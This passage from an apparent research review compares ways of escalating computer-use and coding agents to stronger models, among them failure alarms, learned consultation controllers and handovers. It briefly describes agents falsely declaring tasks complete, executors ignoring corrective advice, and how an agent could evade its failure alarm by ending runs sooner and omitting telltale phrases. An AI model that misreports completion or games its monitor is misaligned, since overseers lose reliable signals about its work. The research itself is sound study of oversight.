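| With the alarm | 70 failures, and 46 successes on which the alarm had fired | 23 gained, 8 lost | 305 |
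| With perfect routing | Failures only, with Opus 5 as planner | 23 gained | 313 |

Solving 313 tasks would require knowing in advance which ones the Qwen agent will fail and leaving every successful run undisturbed. The figure of 305 includes the losses from false alarms. At the 20% limit, the alarm fired on 46 of the 290 successes, and the system solved only 38 of those tasks when it ran them again. The net gain is 15 tasks, or about 4 percentage points, with Opus 5 called on roughly a quarter of all tasks.

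The trigger based on the agent's claims would have escalated only seven failures to Opus 5. If Opus 5 had solved the same share of those, the gain would have been about two tasks, before subtracting any losses among the 23 successes.

Even the gain of 15 may overestimate the alarm's contribution. An agent that fails a task once may succeed on a second try without help, and Kumar and colleagues note that 13 changed results in each arm would be consistent with ordinary variation between runs. All 70 failures got a second try, whether or not the alarm sounded, but the 244 successes without an alarm didn't, so none of those successes could turn into a failure by chance. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues describe the totals as two-attempt measurements. They also didn't test calling Opus 5 at random moments, so the experiment can't show how much the alarm's choice of runs mattered.

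*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) did compare its trigger with random escalation on OSWorld. The trigger, which also ignores the agent's claims, compares a small model's current internal activity with its activity in past successes and failures, and hands the task to Opus 5 when the current activity looks more like the failures. Across four small models, the system solved 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points more tasks than random escalation at the same rate. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the small model, the system solved 73.7% of tasks, about the same as Opus 5 alone (72.9%), at 19% lower cost.

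Choosing when to escalate accounts for only part of that lead. In the Qwen3.5 test, escalating at random solved 61.7% of tasks, and using the trigger alone raised this to 67.9%. The rest of the lead came from a component that monitors Opus 5 after the handover and sometimes makes it reconsider an action. The method also needs access to the small model's internal activity, which commercial services usually don't provide.

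### When a correct alarm does harm

The eight lost successes matter more as the agent improves. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a formula for the trade-off. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails alone, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

change in success rate = pr − (1 − p)d

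and intervention helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d).

In the CURA experiment, r is 23 out of 70 and d is 8 out of 290, so intervention helps if the agent fails more than about 8% of its tasks. The Qwen agent failed 20%. If an agent failed only 5% and the other two rates stayed the same, the alarm would lower its success rate by about one percentage point. This is a rough estimate, since two of the eight losses happened in runs where Opus 5 never intervened.

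Vasudev and colleagues found much larger losses with a different kind of intervention. Their monitor rated a random failed run as more likely to fail than a random successful one 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning, without calling a stronger model. On one set of questions, this intervention cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38.5% or lower, depending on the version, but barely affected another model. A developer therefore needs to measure how an intervention affects runs that were going well, as well as how accurately the alarm predicts failure. Vasudev and colleagues suggest a pilot of about 50 tasks.

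### Quiet failures and the limits of the guarantee

CURA works best when a failing agent struggles for a long time. At the 10% limit, it caught 17 of the 28 failures on tasks that involved several programs, but only 2 of 9 in the browser and none of the 5 in the word processor and media player. In the missed runs, the agent typically finished quickly, repeated little, and confidently claimed success.

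The case-study task shows why more sensitive behavioural signals wouldn't catch every failure. The agent had to edit a document, and its plan contained wrong assumptions about the required style. It carried out the plan correctly and scored 0.29. When Kumar and colleagues supplied the right content, the same executor scored 0.99, and its behaviour looked equally normal in both runs. Only a check of the plan or the finished document could have found the error.

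The guarantee covers only the false-alarm rate, not the share of failures the alarm catches, and it holds only for runs like those used to set the threshold. When Opus 5 took over the planning, the false-alarm rate with the old threshold tripled. A developer who changes a model in the system therefore needs to collect new successful runs and reset the threshold. Signals that help with one model may also not help with another. For UI-TARS, which tends to fail by looping, adding the behavioural signals to run length made the predictions slightly worse.

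Collecting enough successes can be difficult on harder tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 much longer tasks, and the best agent in its tests, based on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them, or about 22. Even if an alarm stayed silent in all 22 successful runs, that wouldn't certify with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is at most 10%, because an alarm with a true rate of 10% would stay silent in all 22 about one time in ten. By the same calculation, certification would take at least 29 successful runs, plus others to establish normal behaviour.

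An agent could also learn to avoid triggering the alarm by writing less, ending its runs sooner and leaving out phrases such as "not working". Kumar and colleagues studied agents with no reason to do this, and advise developers never to train an agent against its own alarm.

Checks at intermediate points can catch some quiet failures. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) combines an alarm for stuck behaviour with a small classifier that recognises when the agent seems to have completed a meaningful part of the task. When the classifier detects this, a stronger model compares the screen with the user's request and takes over if the work has gone off course. A small agent solved 43.3% of OSWorld tasks alone and 58.2% with Kimi K2.5 as the stronger model. Kimi K2.5 alone solved 60.1%, at more than twice the cost. Each check helped on its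 own, and the two together worked best.

These checks depend on the stronger model seeing the error in the screenshots and recent steps, and it may miss the error if the screen looks right. *VLAA-GUI* (2026) describes an agent that checks for completeness and breaks out of loops. The agent solved 77.5% of OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, but false completion was still its most common failure.

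## The ARIA experiments, where a separate controller decides when to consult

In the CURA experiment, only the alarm could call Opus 5, so the results can't show whether the alarm or the executor chooses better moments to do so. Sowietzki and colleagues made that kind of comparison by testing the same executor and advisor with several triggers, including letting the model decide for itself, fixed rules, random timing and ARIA (Allocation of Reasoning In Agentic systems), a small controller that learns from past runs when advice is worth requesting. On software repair, the system solved 29.3% of tasks when the model decided and 48.0% when ARIA did.

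### Three contact points and 24 states

The executor is Gemini 3 Flash on a low reasoning setting, and the advisor is Gemini 3.1 Pro on a high one. They work inside Magentic-One, the framework described earlier, whose manager model is called the orchestrator. The advisor reads the task and the full history of the run but has no tools. ARIA can consult it at three contact points, and the advice enters the run differently at each:

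- **Before each new instruction to the executor.** The advice becomes part of the instruction.
- **When a stall forces a new plan.** The advice arrives before the orchestrator writes the plan.
- **Just before delivery.** If the advisor judges that the work is off track, the system allows one more round of revision.

At each contact point, ARIA reduces the run so far to three facts.

| Fact | Possible values |
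|---|---|
| Position in the run | First contact point; second or third; fourth or later; just before delivery |
| Latest output | None yet; no error signal; an error signal, such as a crash or a failed test |
| Earlier advice in this run | Yes; no |

The combinations make 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 states. ARIA never prompts the executor for a progress report. Self-assessment still has some influence, because two of the contact points occur when the orchestrator judges that progress has stalled or that the result is ready. The middle value for output needs careful interpretation, because a patch that fixes the wrong bug can run without any error signal.

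### What a consultation has to earn

For each state, ARIA keeps two averages, one for the practice runs in which it consulted there and one for those in which it stayed silent. A run scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, minus a charge κ for each consultation. Advice that ARIA has already paid for doesn't count against later decisions, so the score credited to a decision is

score = result − κ × (consultations at that point or later)

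κ is about 0.03 on the software tasks. If a run consults at its second and fifth contact points and succeeds, the first two decisions score 0.94, the next three score 0.97, and any later ones score 1. A single consultation is worth making if it raises the chance of success by more than about 3 percentage points.

ARIA trained on 150 to 160 runs per benchmark, using tasks that don't appear in the test. It made some choices at random, 40% at first and falling to 10%, so that both averages in a state would get some data. For the test, Sowietzki and colleagues froze the table, and ARIA took whichever action had the higher average, with at most four consultations per task.

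Shaikh's rule needs estimates of both the executor's and the stronger model's chances of success. ARIA needs neither, because it learns directly how much consulting the stronger model has helped in similar situations. The weakness is that its 24 states group very different situations together.

### Results on three benchmarks

The test used 50 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 40 telecom tasks from τ²-bench, and ran each task three times. In the model-decided condition, the orchestrator could pick the advisor whenever it chose which agent should act next. The fixed rules followed Anthropic's recommendations for its advisor tool and triggered calls near the start, before delivery and when work stalled. Random timing triggered calls with a fixed probability, chosen to roughly match ARIA's number of calls. The constant-calls condition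 triggered a call at every contact point until the four calls ran out.

Each cell shows the share of tasks solved and the cost of one pass through the benchmark.

| System | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 18.0%, $11.48 | 21.3%, $9.76 | 72.5%, $5.07 |
| Model-decided calls | 29.3%, $15.77 | 30.0%, $18.47 | 87.5%, $6.16 |
| Random timing | 28.0%, $17.33 | 30.7%, $22.25 | 85.8%, $8.24 |
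| Constant calls | 34.0%, $21.39 | 35.3%, $27.94 | 87.5%, $9.01 |
| Fixed rules | 41.3%, $21.50 | 34.7%, $27.47 | 83.3%, $7.13 |
| ARIA | 48.0%, $22.09 | 34.7%, $24.93 | 93.3%, $7.77 |
| Advisor's model alone | 62.0%, $45.90 | 51.3%, $60.99 | 98.3%, $22.50 |

To compare systems with different costs, Sowietzki and colleagues calculate the share of the performance gap that each one recovers:

share of gap recovered = (system's success − executor's success) / (stronger model's success − executor's success)

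The share of cost uses the same formula with dollars in place of success rates. Excess recovery is the share of the gap minus the share of the cost. Sending a random half of the tasks to the stronger model would recover half the gap for half the extra cost, an excess recovery of zero. On SWE-bench, ARIA recovered 30 of the 44 percentage points (68%) for $10.61 of the $34.42 extra cost (31%), an excess recovery of 0.37.

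| Excess recovery | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-decided calls | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Random timing | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Constant calls | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Fixed rules | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| ARIA | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

ARIA's clearest advantage was over random timing on SWE-bench, where ARIA solved 72 of 150 runs with 2.78 calls per task and random timing solved 42 with 2.53. ARIA solved only ten more runs than the fixed rules, and each system's success rate typically varied by three or four points between repeats. On Terminal-Bench, ARIA tied with the fixed rules and did slightly worse than constant calls, though it cost less than either. Sowietzki and colleagues suggest that a learned policy works best where similar decisions recur across tasks, and the Terminal-Bench tasks have little in common.

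### The model's own calls

Sowietzki and colleagues don't name the model behind the orchestrator, but their billing records suggest it was the cheaper one, Gemini 3 Flash. If Flash had produced every token in the model-decided SWE-bench runs, a pass would have cost about $14.50. The actual cost was $15.77, and about 20 calls to the advisor can account for the difference. So the cheaper model apparently decided when to ask, but it did so as the orchestrator, not while doing the repair.

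It made an average of 0.41 consultation calls per task on SWE-bench, 0.61 on Terminal-Bench and 0.48 on τ²-bench. Between 64% and 77% of these calls came in the final third of the run, compared with 47% of ARIA's calls on SWE-bench, 25% on Terminal-Bench and 7% on τ²-bench.

These few calls look like good value. On SWE-bench, the model-decided system solved about as many tasks as random timing with a sixth of the calls. Compared with the executor alone, it solved about 28 extra tasks per 100 calls, against 11 for ARIA and 4 for random timing. On the other two benchmarks, it had the second-highest excess recovery after ARIA. Sowietzki and colleagues also tested a version of ARIA with a charge five times as high, which made 1.55 calls per task on SWE-bench. It solved 29.3% of the tasks, exactly as many as the model-decided system, and cost slightly more. (They recalculated this version from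 the original practice runs and didn't train it afresh.)

Some of that value may not have come from the advice. The model-decided runs on SWE-bench used 67% more tokens than the executor alone, although at most 41% of those runs can have included a consultation. Adding the advisor to the list of agents may have changed how the orchestrator ran the task in general. Sowietzki and colleagues matched the number of randomly timed calls to ARIA's count, not the model's, so we can't tell whether the model timed its calls better than chance.

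The case against letting the model decide when to consult rests on the runs in which it never did. At 0.41 calls per task, at least 59% of the SWE-bench runs had no consultation. Only 29.3% of all runs succeeded, so at least about 30% failed without the orchestrator asking for help. Some of those tasks were beyond the advisor too, but the stronger model alone solved more than twice as many tasks as the model-decided system. With the model deciding, about three-quarters of the performance gap remained on SWE-bench, 71% on Terminal-Bench and 42% on τ²-bench.

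The orchestrator may have had low confidence in the work and continued without calling the advisor, as in the experiments that separated belief from threshold, so the low call rate doesn't show that it judged the work to be going well. Presenting the advisor differently might also have produced more calls, as changing the prompt did with Anthropic's tool. To call the advisor, the orchestrator had to choose it over an agent that could do some of the work, whereas an executor with Anthropic's tool consults its advisor and then continues working.

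### When the executor grades its own answer

AutoMix, the cascade described at the start of the report, was another comparison system and used self-assessment more directly. It gives the whole task to the stronger model if the executor's check of its own answer fails. The number of tasks it handed over comes from the billing records, and the failure counts below are calculated from the executor's usual success rate.

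| Benchmark | Executor's runs | Failures | Handed over by AutoMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 150 | about 123 | 107 |
| Terminal-Bench | 150 | about 118 | 9 |
| τ²-bench | 120 | about 33 | 98 |

On Terminal-Bench, the self-check caught at most 9 of about 118 failures, a false-positive rate of at least 92%, and AutoMix solved 22.0% of the tasks compared with 21.3% for the executor alone. On τ²-bench, at least 65 of its 98 handovers were needless, and it cost more than using the stronger model for everything ($24.98 against $22.50). The same method, with the same executor, therefore made opposite errors on the two benchmarks, and a developer who had tuned it on one would have had no warning of how it would behave on the other.

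The other two task-level systems didn't rely on self-assessment and did little better. RouteLLM, which picks a model from the request, solved 30.0% of the SWE-bench tasks for $25.03. FrugalGPT, which uses a separate scorer, solved 31.3% for $22.61. ARIA solved 48.0% for less money than either.

### Asking just before delivery

More than half of ARIA's calls on SWE-bench (53.5%) came just before delivery, which may be because consulting at that point seemed to help in the practice runs. ARIA sometimes chose at random whether to consult during those runs, so Sowietzki and colleagues could compare runs that consulted in a given state with runs that didn't. When the executor was about to deliver, had no error in its latest output and had not yet received advice, consulting raised the estimated success rate by 54 percentage points. The 95% interval is wide, from 15 to 85 points, but the estimates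 were also positive for the other delivery states on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench that had enough data to give a clear result.

An overconfident executor is hardest to catch when it has judged the task complete and nothing on the screen shows otherwise. A fixed checkpoint would still call the advisor at that point.

The timing of the checks may also explain why constant calls did badly on SWE-bench. ARIA's runs there averaged 5.7 contact points, so a system that consults at every one will often use up its four calls before the work is ready for review. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the limit to ten, constant calls solved 54.7% of the tasks, more than ARIA did, for about $28. Excess recovery was 0.36, and the efficiency was almost the same as ARIA's with no training. On τ²-bench, the extra calls lowered the success rate and pushed excess recovery below zero, so a developer would have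 to test constant calls before relying on them.

Early advice helped less than Anthropic's guidance for its advisor tool suggests. None of the three controllers trained on SWE-bench learned to consult at the first contact point. A system that consulted only there solved 24.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, and 70.0% of the τ²-bench tasks, slightly fewer than the executor alone. The executor hasn't read any files at that point, so the result is consistent with Anthropic's warning about calling too early.

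On τ²-bench, 82% of ARIA's calls came at the fourth contact point or later but before delivery. The telecom runs averaged about 18 contact points, so that stage covers most of the run, and the figure is little help in working out exactly when the calls came.

### One pair of models and a table for each benchmark

The study uses one executor, one advisor and one framework. The executor failed 82% of the SWE-bench runs, so advice had many chances to help. By comparison, Sonnet 5 failed about a quarter of Anthropic's own set of software tasks. With an executor that succeeds more often, more of the same number of calls would be made on tasks it could complete without help.

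A developer would have to train a new table for each kind of task, which takes at least 150 practice runs with a reliable check of success. Even then, the resulting table depends a good deal on chance. On Terminal-Bench, the three controllers agreed on what to do in only 6 of the 17 states that Sowietzki and colleagues list. The researchers also used known results to choose the practice tasks, dropping those that neither model could solve. The 50 Terminal-Bench test tasks included 15 that neither model could solve, so the test mix was harder than the practice mix, and ARIA probably made some of its calls on tasks where no advice could have helped.

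### Advice that changed nothing

When ARIA failed on SWE-bench, the most common reason was that the executor received relevant advice and didn't act on it. Sowietzki and colleagues sorted failed runs using a published list of 14 failure types for multi-agent systems. This type, called ignored input, was the main problem in 58% of ARIA's failed runs. Verification failures, such as delivering a result without properly checking it, were the main problem in 34%, compared with 86% when the executor worked alone.

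| System on SWE-bench | Mainly failed verification | Mainly ignored input |
|---|---|---|
| Model-decided calls | 83% | 0% |
| Random timing | 68% | 16% |
| Fixed rules | 46% | 47% |
| ARIA | 34% | 58% |

These figures are shares of each system's failures, and ARIA failed less often than the others. But ignored advice was also the main fault in more runs, about 45 for ARIA compared with about 17 under random timing, although the two systems made similar numbers of calls. ARIA consults most often just before delivery, which is when the executor ignored advice most.

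Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also the advisor, did the sorting. People checked 40 of its labels and agreed with 35, but for ARIA's runs they agreed with only 7 of 10. Most of the disagreements involved ignored input or faulty verification, so the 58% is approximate. The people also confirmed that whenever the advisor's last message had warned that a run was off track, the executor had received the warning, changed nothing, and declared the task complete.

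So an executor can still falsely believe it has finished after a consultation meant to correct it. In the earlier formula for the whole system's success, a better trigger reduces the share of failures that go unreported (f). But if the executor ignores the advice, the stronger model rescues a smaller share of the escalated failures (r).

*Collective Reasoning, Single-Writer Execution* (2026) found a similar pattern in a system where specialist models review an executor's plan. The executor changed its next action in 3 of 12 cases when the advice departed from the plan, and in 30 of 75 when the reviews confirmed it. These results give no sign that contrary advice had an effect, but twelve cases are too few to rule one out.

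Advice may also fail because it doesn't suit the model that receives it. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a small advisor by rewarding it only when the agent it advised succeeded, so advice that the agent ignored did not increase its reward. The agent, Qwen3-4B, decided when to ask, up to three times per task. On simulated household tasks, it succeeded 24% of the time alone, 30% with advice from the much larger Kimi K3, and 50% with the trained advisor, which also had 4 billion parameters. The agent controlled the timing in both advised conditions, so most of the difference between them probably comes from the content of the advice. If an agent ignores a strong advisor, changing the advice may help more than changing the trigger.

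### Training the small model to ask

ARIA leaves both models unchanged, whereas SWE-Protégé (2026), by Kon and colleagues, trains a small software-engineering model both to recognise when it needs an expert and to act on the expert's guidance. Kim, Li and Lee (2026) point out in *Learning to Ask* that this training penalises every run in which the small model doesn't consult the expert, including runs that needed no help, so the model can't learn to work alone when that would be best.

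Kim and colleagues trained a model to ask for advice only when it needed it. They first measured how often Qwen2.5-7B solved each practice problem without help in 16 attempts, and marked a problem as needing advice if it succeeded 12 times or fewer. They then rewarded the model for asking on those problems and for not asking on the rest. Before training, the model asked less often on harder mathematics problems (the correlation between difficulty and asking was −0.32). After training, it asked much more often on harder problems (a correlation of 0.75), from about 20% of the time on an easier test to 85% on a competition-level one. It also tended to ask earlier on harder problems, although the training didn't reward this.

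A small model can therefore learn to ask for help at better times when it is trained with ground truth about its own success. The experiments used single problems with at most one call each, so they don't show that the same training would work for an agent partway through a long task.

In *Sibyl*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents for longer tasks. Their small model has 0.6 billion parameters and can ask Qwen3.7-Max to choose its next action. To learn when it should ask, they replayed its failed runs and let the larger model choose one action at a time. If changing a single action turned the failure into a success, they used that point as an example of when to ask. This tests whether help would have made a difference, which an agent's confidence can't establish.

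| | ALFWorld (household tasks) | WebShop (online shopping) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| After training to work alone | 90.0% | 60.8% |
| After training to consult as well | 95.2% | 80.4% |
| Calls per task | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max alone | 82.4% | 46.4% |

Most of the improvement came before the model could consult anyone. The later training also taught it to imitate the advice it had received, so not all of the remaining improvement comes from asking at the right time. On WebShop, another training method gave the same small model a success rate of 80.6% with no calls. Fang and colleagues compare their system with two external routers, which reached about 65% on ALFWorld, but those routers worked with a small model without this training. The comparison therefore can't show that a model that decides for itself beats an external controller.

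### Handing over control

An executor can't ignore a stronger model that replaces it. *Know When to Escalate* (Zhang, Xiang and Fleming, 2026) describes CARE, a system for simulated robots in which a critic decides which of two models acts. The local executor is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the stronger model is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is slower because it runs in the cloud. The critic reads the recent history and the local model's proposed action, then chooses between the labels "local" and "cloud". CARE turns the probabilities of the two labels into a score. Claude takes over when the score falls below one threshold and keeps control until the score rises above a second, higher one. The gap between the thresholds stops the system from switching back and forth during a recovery.

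| Benchmark | Local model alone | CARE | Claude alone | Requests that went to Claude under CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat | 64.2% | 92.5% | 91.7% | 24% |
| EmbodiedBench | 40.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 34% |
| VLABench | 71.2% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 34% |

The critic is the same model as the local executor with a different prompt, so CARE is a form of self-assessment. It worked fairly well when Claude handled 30% to 50% of the requests. On the Habitat tasks that the local model had failed alone, CARE then succeeded 88% to 93% of the time, compared with 74% to 79% for random and regularly spaced handovers with the same use of Claude. When Claude handled only about 20% of requests, the three methods did about equally well.

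CARE's critic differs from the orchestrator in Sowietzki and colleagues' study in ways that might explain its success. It must answer at every step or every third step, so it can't neglect to ask for help. It answers a narrow question about one proposed action, and the system reads probabilities and sets the threshold. A failed grasp is also easier to see than a subtly wrong patch. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

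A model that takes over partway through a task needs information about what has already happened. Zhang and colleagues restarted 20 Habitat runs from the moment of a handover. The system finished all 20 when it had a record of completed steps and recent failures, but only 5 without one. The critic never called Claude in 43% of the Habitat runs, and 7% of those runs failed, so it failed to escalate in about four of the roughly nine runs that failed overall. The tests took place in simulation, so they don't show how CARE would perform with noisy sensors or a dropped connection on a physical robot.
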